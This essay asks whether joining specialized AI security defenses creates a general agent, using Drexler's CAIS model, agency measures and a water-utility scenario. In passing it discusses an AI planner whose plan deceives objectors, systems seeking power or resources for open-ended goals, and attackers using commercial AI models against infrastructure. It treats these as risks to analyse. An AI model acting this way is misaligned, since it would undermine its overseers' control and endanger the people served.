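# Does Joining Specialized AI Defenses Together Recreate a General Agent?

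## The question and the argument behind it

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI in which many systems, each with a limited task, together supply the abilities that earlier writers expected from one superintelligent machine. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He meant it partly as a description, since AI products at the time already had this form, and partly as advice. He thought a world of specialized systems would be easier to keep safe than one with a single system that plans and acts for itself.

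Defense against attackers is a difficult case for Drexler's model. An attacker can spread an attack across the areas covered by several specialized systems, so that none of them has enough information to flag it. The obvious remedy is to join the systems, but a defense that monitors everything, infers the attacker's goals and responds wherever he acts begins to resemble the single planning machine that Drexler hoped to avoid. There is a five-premise argument that joining specialized defenses must lead to this result, and each premise sounds reasonable on its own.

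### Services and agents

Much of the writing on superintelligence that Drexler was answering, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), pictured a powerful AI as a rational agent that has a goal, forms plans, and acts on the world to achieve as much of its goal as it can. Drexler regards this picture as an idealized human decision maker with the human details removed, and he suggests starting from what engineers build. AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks for somebody. In his words, services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), similarly defines a service as an AI system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time.

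The bounds apply to the task, not to the system's knowledge. Drexler's favorite example is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks will do better with extensive knowledge of chemistry, and an ideal translator would also have knowledge of history, engineering and human psychology. Yet it only takes in one string of characters and puts out another. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes such a translator as superintelligent but says he would not call it an agent. By the same reasoning, a system that screens telephone calls for fraud could draw on everything written about deception and still be a service.

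The word "comprehensive" refers to the whole collection of services. AI can develop new AI services, so the collection can produce one for any task that lacks it. This makes the collection general even if no single service is. Drexler expects some services to gather and coordinate others, and he predicts that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic". Joining services is therefore already part of his model, so anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to specify which kind of joining they mean.

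Drexler's model includes agents too. In the talk, he is inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world, and he counts self-driving cars. He calls agents "useful products", but denies that anyone needs a single agent with an unlimited remit to have general capabilities. The concern is therefore general agents rather than agents as such. A general agent is a system with broad competence that plans and acts on its own authority towards an open-ended goal, meaning one with no fixed end point, list of means or limit of scope. Taking a passenger to the station has a fixed end point, but "Keep this company safe from whatever anyone may try" does not, and it also leaves open the means and how far beyond the company's own premises they may reach.

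The main reason to expect separate services to be safer concerns what Bostrom called convergent instrumental goals. A system with almost any large and lasting aim has reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, because all of these help it achieve that aim. Drexler accepts this for aims of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, but not for bounded tasks. A translation system that has to deliver a page in ten seconds gains nothing from resources it could acquire by next year, however intelligent it is.

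He also argues that optimization, which many people had assumed makes AI more dangerous, removes abilities a task does not need if developers penalize the system for the computation it uses. An efficient translator will not plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. Separating services also lets developers test a stable product for a specific purpose at length before they release it, and set one service to criticize another's proposals. Shah points out that services communicate through defined channels, so people can monitor which other services a given one calls even if its inner workings are opaque.

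Shah himself had doubts about these arguments. He thought that systems trained end to end usually beat systems with a designed structure, and he expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build one. In the comments under his summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked why nobody would simply assemble a general agent from services. Drexler grants in his report that combined services could behave like a unitary agent and that unintended agent-like behavior "must be a real concern". But he argues that services have no natural tendency to collapse into one agent. They can compete and have opposed tasks, and a set of rational agents need not maximize any common goal.

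That reply leaves open a harder case, in which a defender, unlike Dai's builder, doesn't want a general agent. He may have chosen separate services for exactly Drexler's reasons, and then find that each gap he closes brings his system a little closer to being one.

### Four harmless events

A water utility might have four specialized defenses. One screens help-desk calls for fraud, one watches account logins, one checks payments, and one monitors the industrial controls that run the pumps. Each of these areas is a domain, and each defense is a service whose task is limited to its domain.

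One morning a man calls the help desk, says he is a contractor locked out of his account, and convinces the staff to reset it. A little later someone logs in to the contractor's account from a new device. In the afternoon a supplier's payment details change. That evening somebody changes a setting on a pump.

Each of these events has an innocent explanation, which is usually the right one. Contractors forget passwords, people buy new phones, suppliers change banks, and operators adjust pumps as part of their job. A defense that raised an alarm at every such event would wear out the staff within a week. So all four defenses let their event pass, and each is right to do so given the information it has. The danger is in the sequence of events, which no one is assigned to check. A cross-domain attack is an attack of this kind, with steps in several domains that each look harmless to the defense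 that sees them.

The problem is the narrow scope of the four services, not their quality. More information about devices and contractors' habits might help a login defense slightly, but as long as its task is limited to logins, it has no way to connect this login with a pump.

### The argument

The worry about joined defenses can now take the form of an argument.

1. Cross-domain attacks get past defenses that each see only one domain.
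2. Closing the gaps requires joining what the defenses see.
3. It also requires inferring the attacker's aim and directing joint responses.
4. Against an inventive attacker, that takes general competence and an open-ended goal.
5. Humans are too slow to supply the direction themselves.

So an adequate joined defense is a general agent.

At the utility, somebody compares the four reports and sees that they may belong together. The right response depends on the caller's aim, so somebody has to estimate it. If he wants money, the payment is urgent and the pump may be an accident, but if he wants to damage the water supply, the payment may be a distraction. The responses also affect one another, since locking the account may warn the attacker and hurry him into whatever else he has prepared. Next month another attacker arrives by a route nobody has thought of, and a list of known attacks and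 responses is no use against him. If his software makes each new move within seconds, the duty manager cannot approve each countermove. Piece by piece, the defense has come to meet the definition of a general agent, because it has broad competence, plans in every domain, pursues a goal with no stopping point and acts without asking.

Some survey evidence suggests that a warning is often not enough for a security team to stop an attack. This supports the step from joining what the defenses see to directing what they do, which may look like the weakest in the argument. DQ Channels' *Sophos ransomware report exposes retail's growing security gaps* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Sophos of 217 technology and security leaders at retail organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Firewalls detected 59% of the attacks before the attackers deployed the ransomware,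 yet attackers still encrypted data in 60% of cases. Sophos concludes that companies should connect their identity, email, endpoint and network defenses so that they respond together. This is roughly premise 3, though it comes from a company that sells security products. The figures show a gap between noticing an attack and stopping it, but not what would close that gap, because accurate alerts that staff read too late would produce the same numbers.

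Two other parts of the argument are open to doubt. Premise 4 combines two separate requirements, general competence and an open-ended goal. Drexler's translator has a great deal of general competence but no open-ended goal. An inventive attacker plausibly requires a defense with wide knowledge, but showing that the defense also needs an open-ended goal takes a separate argument.

The conclusion also puts everything into one system, while the premises require only that somebody or something infer the aim, choose the responses and hold the goal. The utility's managers could hold the goal while one service infers the aim and another chooses the responses. If that arrangement works, all five premises could be true and the conclusion false. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that an attacker who slipped between four defenses can also try to slip between the parts of this arrangement,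 and that if he succeeds, dividing the work has only moved the gap. Whether he would succeed depends on how the parts fit together, so it can't be determined from the definitions alone.

Premise 5 is ambiguous because "direction" could mean choosing each countermove or deciding beforehand which countermoves the utility is ever prepared to make. Humans are probably too slow to do the first against fast software, but they have time to do the second. Drexler noticed this distinction long before anyone applied it to joined defenses. He allows that the need for quick reactions in markets and on battlefields can push control of tactics over to AI. He sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they are slower, more is at stake in them and people can evaluate advice about them.

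### How well attacks get through

Premise 1 is the easiest to compare with events, and the best-known case is the April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S). In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman told members of Parliament that the attackers got in on 17 April by "sophisticated impersonation", partly through a third party, and that M&S noticed them on 19 April. Computer Weekly's *One year on from the M&S cyber attack* (2026) gives more detail from security specialists, who speak for their own firms and not for M&S. They say somebody telephoned an outside service desk, pretended to be an employee and had a password reset, after which the attackers took the company's central database of accounts and encrypted its servers. Norman put the loss at about £300 million of profit before insurance and other recoveries, some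 of it because M&S shut down its own systems to protect them. The case fits premise 1 well, since the intrusion spread from another firm's help desk to M&S's accounts and servers and went unnoticed for two days. But Norman did not say what each of the company's defenses had recorded, so the case cannot show that every step looked harmless to the system watching it.

The Co-op, another British retailer, came under attack in the same month and did better. Rob Elsey, its chief digital officer, told the same sub-committee that the attackers had impersonated a colleague, answered the security questions and got the account reset. About an hour later they began to misuse it. Their activity would at first have looked like a colleague's, but the Co-op's defenses restricted the account within minutes, and some days later blocked software inside the network that was trying to contact the attackers.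 No ransomware ran, but the attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

If premise 1 means that cross-domain attacks always get past specialized defenses, the Co-op case is a counterexample, or close to one. The reset got through, but later defenses caught what followed. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that some of these attacks get through and do serious harm, because an adequate defense has to handle those too. But the weaker premise makes the remedy less urgent. A company can close some of the gap between domains by making each defense quick and keeping its systems apart, as the Co-op did with its payments and online shops.

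Attackers still routinely use impersonation. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 attackers reversed the roles, posing as help desk staff and talking employees into giving them remote access, and that ransomware followed in one case.

The last step of the water utility story, from office systems to a pump, has less evidence behind it. The closest case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026), the intruders compromised the office network with the help of commercial AI models, then tried to reach the plant's controls and failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water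 utility OT systems* adds that the security firm Dragos found no evidence of compromise in the operational systems. Attacks on water controls are common. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 100 water systems under attack in July 2026 alone. But these attackers typically went straight for controllers reachable from the internet, so they didn't need to cross from an office network.

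The Monterrey intruders also seem to have had no earlier experience with industrial controls, and the AI model picked out a system next to the plant as a promising target. Crossing from one domain into another used to take an expert in each. If a general-purpose model can supply enough of the missing expertise, more attackers will be able to try it, and defenses that each cover one domain will more often face attackers who can work across several. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of a trend, but the intruders are the kind of attacker premise 4 describes.

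### The shared picture and the unified planner

Joining defenses can mean very different things. The mildest version is a shared picture, which combines reports from all domains into one account of what is happening and has no power to act. At the utility, the duty manager might see a message that a contractor's account was reset this morning and came back on a new device, and that a supplier's bank details and a pump setting have changed since then. The manager then calls the contractor on a number from the files. None of this needs an open-ended goal, because the system only turns reports into a summary, much as a translation system turns text from one language into another. Drexler would recognize it as one of his coordinating services.

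The other extreme is a unified planner, a single system that infers the attacker's intent and directs responses in every domain. It infers that the caller is probably after the water supply, locks the account, holds the payment and restores the pump's old setting, then watches what he does next and responds. This planner need not be a general agent, because its operators could restrict it to this one incident, a short list of actions and the next six hours. But if they tell it only to keep the utility safe and leave the rest to it, it has every feature in the definition of a general agent.

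The dispute is about designs that fall between the shared picture, which hardly anyone would call a general agent, and a planner free to act as it chooses, which almost everyone would. A defense could estimate the attacker's goal and next steps (intent inference) and pass the estimate to a person without acting on it. It could act only from a playbook, a set of responses written in advance in the form "if this is observed, do that". Or it could act under a mandate, an authority that humans give in advance and limit in purpose, permitted actions and duration. A mandate is meant for attacks that move too fast for a human to judge each action before the defense takes it. In Drexler's military example, AI systems execute tactics at machine speed while commanders choose among strategic options that other AI systems have prepared.

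Dai argued to Shah that a bounded planning service could still produce an unbounded plan. If someone asks the service for a way to cure cancer, it might run for an hour and stop, but its plan might include deceiving anyone who would object. Shah granted that he had put his case wrongly. He suggested that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan instead of the service, and that people would find them easier to spot there, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why. His answer works only if somebody reads the plan before anything carries it out. Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed that step and sent the plans directly to machines. A utility under attack at machine speed has the same reason to remove it.

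## What would make a defense a general agent

Computer scientists don't agree on what an agent is, so whether joined defenses "recreate" a general agent depends partly on the definition used. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. Russell and Norvig's, from 1995, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues' definition, from 2023, requires actions that keep serving a goal over an extended period without the behavior being specified in advance, which excludes a playbook of any length. The water utility had four agents by Russell and Norvig's definition before any defenses were joined, but it may have had none by Shavit and colleagues'.

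### Maximizing expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an exact account of rational choice, which writers on superintelligence later borrowed. It sets four conditions on how a person ranks gambles over possible outcomes. First, he can compare any two gambles. Second, if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C. Third, in that same case, he likes some mixture of A and C, say a 30% chance of A and otherwise C, exactly as much as B. Fourth, if he prefers A to B, he still does when both are mixed with a third gamble in the same proportion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if he had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

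Suppose the water utility's payment defense assigns a value of 1 to paying a genuine supplier on time, 0.9 to delaying a payment to check it, and 0 to paying a thief. If the chance of fraud is *p*, paying at once has an expected value of 1 − *p* and holding the payment has a value of 0.9, so the defense holds any payment with a chance of fraud above 10%.

Drexler points out that the conditions are easy to satisfy. A system visibly violates them only if it makes choices that no utility function could explain. A system that does nothing never makes such choices, and neither does one that values all outcomes equally or one that acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. His translator also passes because it is a fixed function, and a playbook passes if we assign the highest value to whatever it prescribes.

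This matters because much of the worry about superintelligence rested on the argument that intelligence leads to rationality, rationality to maximizing expected utility, and maximizing expected utility to the pursuit of power. Drexler's examples are counterexamples to the last step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions do mean more for a system that acts thousands of times on pumps, accounts and money than for one that does nothing, which nobody feared. But the danger then comes from the thousands of actions and the things they affect, and the conditions cover neither. A system that violates the conditions can also be dangerous. For example, a planner that ranked two responses one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday would violate them and could still shut off the water.

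### Prediction and experiment

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). People can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett thought people could justifiably treat a system as an agent when that last assumption helped them predict it. It clearly helps with a strong chess program, because nobody can follow the program's calculations, but any decent player can guess that it will take an undefended queen. You can predict a thermostat just as well from its wiring diagram.

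At the water utility, the duty manager can look up what a playbook will do next. If the only practical way to predict the unified planner's next move is to work out what would best keep the intruder out, the planner is an agent in Dennett's sense.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will change its price. The definition is meant to exclude systems that produce the right result by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A test based only on what the rock does could wrongly classify it as having a purpose, even though it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

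Their test is an experiment, at least in principle. They imagine a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse chooses to go right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left would get it the cheese with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it had been going right because of the cheese.

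A thermostat fails this test. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished system generally does not once its developers stop training it.

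The same experiment distinguishes a playbook from a planner. Suppose locking an account no longer stops intruders because they now steal a second one beforehand. The playbook will keep locking accounts until the staff who revise it every month notice and write something better, so it passes only if those staff count as part of the system. A planner passes by itself if it learns about the second account and changes its response.

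Kenton and colleagues' test has only two possible results, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They begin with a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese. For each level of success at that goal, their prediction is the most random behavior that would achieve it, which assumes as little as possible about the system. They then take the prediction that best fits the real behavior and calculate how far it beats random guessing. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing has ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero, as does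 any system measured against a goal it cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also ran two small experiments in a simulated world with a cliff. The system's score for trying to reach the target fell as its choices became more random. The score also fell as the target was made larger and easier to reach, because success at an easy goal is weak evidence of trying. Likewise, if hardly anyone attacked a defense for a year, the lack of break-ins would be weak evidence about its goals.

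A perfect chess program would score very high for winning even though its only goal is to win a game, so a high score is not a warning in itself. The measure also can't always show how far ahead a goal reaches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, the system scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. A short observation can therefore show that a defense has a goal without showing whether that goal extends further into the future.

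Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a second mouse to the grid to compete for the cheese. When one mouse sees the other turn away, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The model for a single mouse no longer fits, and the game-theoretic methods that replace it become exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. A defense always has an opponent too, so an exact goal-directedness score for a working defense is probably out of reach. Cruder tests are still possible. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one from Everitt and colleagues, which first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses that ability on a given task. A water utility could try something similar in an exercise.

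### Six properties

These tests check whether a system pursues a goal at all, but the worry about joined defenses also concerns how large the goal is and how much power the system has to pursue it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more helpful here because they rate agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy has six levels, from a system that can act only as its operator dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts. A system that only observes rates zero even inside a power station, while one with comprehensive control over physical surroundings, such as a controller of critical infrastructure, gets the highest rating. Goal complexity runs from a single simple goal to a top level at which the agent generates its own goals and interprets underspecified objectives. "Keep this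 water utility safe" is about as underspecified as an objective can be.

They also note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings its developers give it. For this purpose, a model that reads the water utility's logs is a different system from the same model with an administrator's password.

An agent needs a goal, knowledge, planning and the power to act, but these don't have to sit in one machine, and a designer can leave some of them with people. On a ship, the owner can choose the destination while a pilot who knows the harbor advises on the course, the captain decides and the crew does the work. The roles are never perfectly separate, since what the pilot looks out for depends on where the ship is going, and a good captain will send someone to take soundings if the chart is doubtful. Drexler adds that organisms need continuous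 existence, self-modification and the pursuit of aims in the wider world, while engineered systems can do without any of them.

Six properties come out of all this, and one can check a defense against each.

- Breadth of competence is the range of domains in which the system can do useful work.
- Open-endedness of goal comes in degrees, since a goal may have no end point and still have fixed means and scope.
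- The planning horizon is how far ahead the system considers the consequences of its choices.
- Authority to act covers whatever the system can change without anyone's approval.
- Persistence over time means that the system carries memory and unfinished aims from one task to the next.
- Some systems can extend their own means, by getting themselves new access, money, tools or abilities.

The list omits intelligence because Drexler's translator is highly intelligent but has only the first property. Five familiar systems show that some of these properties can be present without the others.

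| System | Breadth | Goal | Horizon | Authority | Persistence | New means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | No end point, fixed means and scope | None | Switches the heater | Runs for years without memory | None |
| Translation system | Wide knowledge, one task | Ends with the text | None beyond the text | None | None | None |
| Chess program | One game | Ends with the game | Many moves | Moves its own pieces | One game | Only on the board |
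| Immune system | Many germs, one body | No end point, partly open means, fixed scope | None | Complete within the body | A lifetime, with memory | New antibodies |
| Company | Almost any business | As open as its owners like | Years | Wide, within the law | Can outlive its staff | Hires, borrows and buys |

A goal without an end point isn't enough to make a system a general agent. A thermostat never finishes its job and acts without human approval, but it can only operate one switch and affect one room.

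An ordinary chess program plans well ahead and gathers resources by capturing pieces and turning pawns into queens. It does this only within the game, because it has no representation of anything else. We should be less confident that a general-purpose model asked to win at chess would stay within the game, because it also knows about computers.

The immune system is the closest of the five to a joined defense. It copes with germs that no ancestor ever met by producing antibodies at random and multiplying those that work, and it acts without anyone's approval. It can do terrible damage in autoimmune disease, when it attacks the body's own tissue, but it doesn't plan, so it doesn't anticipate treatment with drugs that suppress it or take steps to prevent that treatment.

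The company has all six properties to some degree, so by this measure it is a general agent made of people. Most companies are still tolerable because laws and competitors limit them, as do employees who can refuse or report an order. Software with the same properties would have no such employees.

The designs for the water utility also differ in which of these properties they have. The shared picture has breadth, and perhaps persistence if it stores old reports, but no authority. The planner with a six-hour limit has breadth and authority but little else on the list. The unrestricted planner also has an open-ended goal. If the operators also let it plan months ahead, keep its memory between incidents and create accounts for itself, it has everything on the list. Joining defenses can therefore recreate a general agent to different degrees, and designers can increase one property while limiting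 the others.

### Which combinations are dangerous

The classic fear is of a system that gathers power to pursue some large aim. Such a system seems to need three properties at once: an open-ended goal, a long planning horizon, and some ability to extend its own means. If either of the first two is missing, the system has little use for resources that would help it later, as Drexler argued about bounded tasks. Blocking the third is probably the weakest protection, because a capable system with a large aim may find a route that nobody thought to close.

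The other three properties affect how much harm the system can do. Authority lets it act before anyone objects, although a planner without authority becomes nearly as dangerous if people carry out its plans without reading them, as in Dai's example. Breadth gives it more ways to act, and persistence lets small gains add up. Drexler notes that digital systems can keep the performance of a task physically separate from long-term memory, so a task need not leave anything behind. But a defense that can write notes where it will later read them has persistence, even if its designers didn't intend it.

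Authority alone creates a more ordinary risk of accidents. A playbook with no goal or plan can still leave a town without water by shutting down a pump on a false alarm. Part of Marks & Spencer's loss came from its own protective shutdown, which people ordered. Such accidents are more likely than a defense seizing power and deserve separate attention, but Drexler did not design his model to prevent them.

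No one has measured how much of each property it takes to produce the feared behavior, so the claim about combinations rests on argument. Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively that AI designs may drift towards a single rational, mind-like system. He sees the crucial question as how close a design must be to such a system before the drift begins. Defense may be a bad place to find the threshold, because each step towards it looks like an improvement. A security team would ask for memory of past incidents, the power to act sooner and permission to install new sensors, all for good reasons.

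### Is agency in the eye of the modeler?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency depends on the observer's reference frame. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to serve that goal. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, and these choices together make up the reference frame.

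The boundary of an agent can depend on what it is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a man's hand can count as part of him or as part of his surroundings, depending on how he is acting. The source of an action depends on which causes the modeler includes, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own test. Goals are too easy to attribute, since one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees as aiming at 20 degrees, and a rock as aiming at the bottom of the hill. Even adaptation is ambiguous, because it can mean giving different outputs for different inputs, which a fixed rule does, or changing the rule itself.

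Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in the grid may not show which. The goal of a planner at the water utility might be to keep this caller out, to keep every intruder out, or to keep the number of alarms low. All three goals could produce the same actions for months.

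Motion, the usual comparison for frame-dependence, suggests how to choose a frame. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but a pedestrian who wants to avoid being hit has good reason to use its speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, but they leave comparing such principles to later work. Anyone assessing a defense wants to foresee harm to the people who depend on it, which rules out the frame in which the rock has goals. MacDermott and colleagues exclude some empty goals more formally. Their measure can be limited to goals about states of the world, leaving out the system's own actions, so that "doing whatever it does" no longer counts as a goal. Once the frame is fixed, the result of an experiment doesn't depend on the observer's preferences.

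Several of the six properties also need little interpretation. An engineer can check which controls a planner can change without approval, what it stores between incidents and whether it can create accounts. The objection still mostly applies to open-endedness and planning horizon, because these depend on which goal the system actually pursues. Operators can read the instructions they gave the system, but a trained system may have learned a slightly different goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system's score may be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure the goal it pursues.

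When judging whether joined defenses form a general agent, the boundary belongs around the software and any memory, accounts and tools it can use without people. The worry about recreating a general agent is about what the software could keep doing if people stopped directing it. If the boundary also included the staff and managers, the water utility would have been a general agent even before it had computers, as any company is.

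## Sharing information across domains

The only joining that Premise 2 of the argument requires is a shared picture, which would be harmless if the system producing it only reported information. But combined reports may reveal little more than separate ones, which would push the utility towards stronger measures. A system that chooses what people see may also already be deciding part of what they do.

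### Where describing stops

Engineers who study pilots and control rooms have long separated knowing what is going on from choosing what to do about it. Their most widely used model is Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. *Situational Awareness*, a short guide from the engineering association IEEE, summarizes the model in three levels. Perception is noticing the facts, as when a pilot reads the altitude. Comprehension is combining those facts into an understanding of the present. Projection is using that understanding to predict what will happen in the near future if nobody acts. At the water utility, perception means noticing four events, comprehension means recognizing that one person may be behind them, and projection means estimating that water pressure will fall by midnight.

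All three levels describe the situation, and description extends only to predicting what will happen if nobody acts. A system that predicts the effects of locking the account and of restoring the pump, then compares them, has already done most of what is needed to choose between the two actions.

The military has its own version, a model of data fusion produced in the late 1980s by a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Department of Defense committee. Data fusion means combining data from several sources to estimate the state of something. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) lists the model's levels. Level 0 estimates signals, such as the reading from a pump's sensor. Level 1 estimates individual objects, such as the pump or the contractor's account. Level 2 estimates relationships among them, including intent, so guessing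 an attacker's aim counts as a kind of description. Level 3 estimates the consequences for one's own assets and goals.

The JDL model moves from description to decision at Level 4, which originally covered control of the sensors and of the fusion process itself. Llinas and colleagues reclassify this level as resource management, which consists of planning, control and action. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, keep Level 4 only for a system's estimates of its own condition and put control in a parallel set of management levels. They also describe a design by Bowman that pairs each estimating unit with a managing unit, and call each pair a "quasi-autonomous agent" with evolving objectives. These engineers were not thinking about superintelligence, but they also found that recombining estimation and control produces something like an agent.

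Level 3 is less clear-cut. To estimate the consequences for the utility's goals, a system needs some account of those goals, such as how much stolen money would be as bad as an hour without water. It can use that account without pursuing the goals, much as an insurance assessor can estimate the damage from a fire without fighting it. But someone has to supply the values, and the managers are the obvious choice. The level numbers are also a poor guide to what a product does. In *Reclassifying Fusion*, Passmore counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, in which "Level 2" has three different meanings.

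### Four events and one probability

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much the utility could gain by combining its reports. Suppose the odds that somebody is attacking it on a given day are 1 to 10,000, or about one day in 27 years. Each event has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is on an attack day than on an ordinary day. If a help desk reset happens on 40% of attack days and 5% of ordinary days, its ratio is 8. Let the ratio be 10 for the login from a new device, 6 for the changed bank details and 12 for the pump setting. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing an event are the prior odds multiplied by the event's ratio.

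The pump change is the most suspicious of the four events, but on its own it raises the odds only to 12 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.12%. If the four events are independent, their ratios multiply to 8 × 10 × 6 × 12 = 5,760. The odds become 5,760 to 10,000, and the probability is 5,760 / 15,760, or about 37%, which is too high for a manager to ignore even though ignoring each report on its own would be reasonable.

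Independence here means that the reset doesn't change the chance of a login from a new device, either on an ordinary day or on an attack day. That is probably false, because a contractor who buys a new phone may be locked out, call the help desk, and then log in from the phone, so one innocent cause explains both events. Suppose the two events together contribute a factor of 12 instead of 80. The combined ratio is then 12 × 6 × 12 = 864, and the probability is about 8%. Once we know about the reset, the login multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, so the first calculation counted much of the same evidence twice. Reports between defenses can also cause double counting. If the login defense has already raised its score because of a note from the help desk, the shared picture shouldn't add the help desk's report as new evidence.

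The prior odds, or base rate, matter just as much. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the same four events would imply only about a 0.6% chance of an attack, even with full independence. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody has counted the attacks that went unnoticed. But the manager doesn't need a precise figure to do something useful. At 8%, calling the contractor is sensible because it takes only a few minutes, while shutting down the pump would be a mistake 92 times in 100.

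### What linking adds in practice

To test this without relying on invented numbers, researchers need records of the same attack from several systems, but such records are scarce. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) provides a dataset of 70 simulated attack sessions and 800 harmless ones, each recorded in system, network and browser logs.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most detailed test, which simulated a company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that resembles them. Each design was judged by the share of attacks it found before raising ten false alarms a day, since analysts can read only so many. A list of known bad patterns, checked against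 one event at a time, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found none within the limit of ten.

The better designs combine weak signals into a risk score for each person, device or program, and discount rules that fire often, as a rough way to account for base rates. In the strong version of this discount, a signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires 30 times a day counts for only 0.8 / (1 + 30/10) = 0.2. This cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without missing any more attacks. The most successful design also spreads risk along links, so that suspicion of a device raises suspicion of the accounts that use it.

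To see what the links contribute, Canale removed only the spreading and kept the attacks and signals the same. Among attacks that crossed two or more layers of the company's systems, the share found within the limit fell from 81% to 62%. Among attacks within one layer, it fell only from 66% to 63%. Premise 2 predicts roughly this pattern, with joining most useful where attacks cross boundaries. The design without spreading leaves a serious gap, but it still found most of the crossing attacks within the limit.

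Canale regards these results as best cases. The simulated company records every layer and suffers about 35 attacks a day, so ten false alarms a day are tolerable. A real company with one attack a year would have to read 3,650 false alarms for each real attack. The links also depend on accurate records of who owns what. When Canale removed the device inventory, his designs treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source, his designs found the test intruders within the limit only once.

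New types of attack were a greater problem. The complete system that Canale recommends found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. Sharing information between defenses does little against an attacker if none of them flags any of the attacker's steps as even slightly unusual, and premise 4 is about that kind of attacker.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft system, already in use, that starts from an incident another detector has flagged and builds a timeline from many security products. It then proposes explanations, including innocent ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. In a smaller test with a newer language model, experts took ten complex incidents, deleted every alert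 about one phase of the attack, and checked whether the system could recover that phase from the raw records. It recovered 66% of the missing activity, and 97% of the alerts it raised were correct. A version that judged each record separately recovered 44%, and 64% of its alerts were correct.

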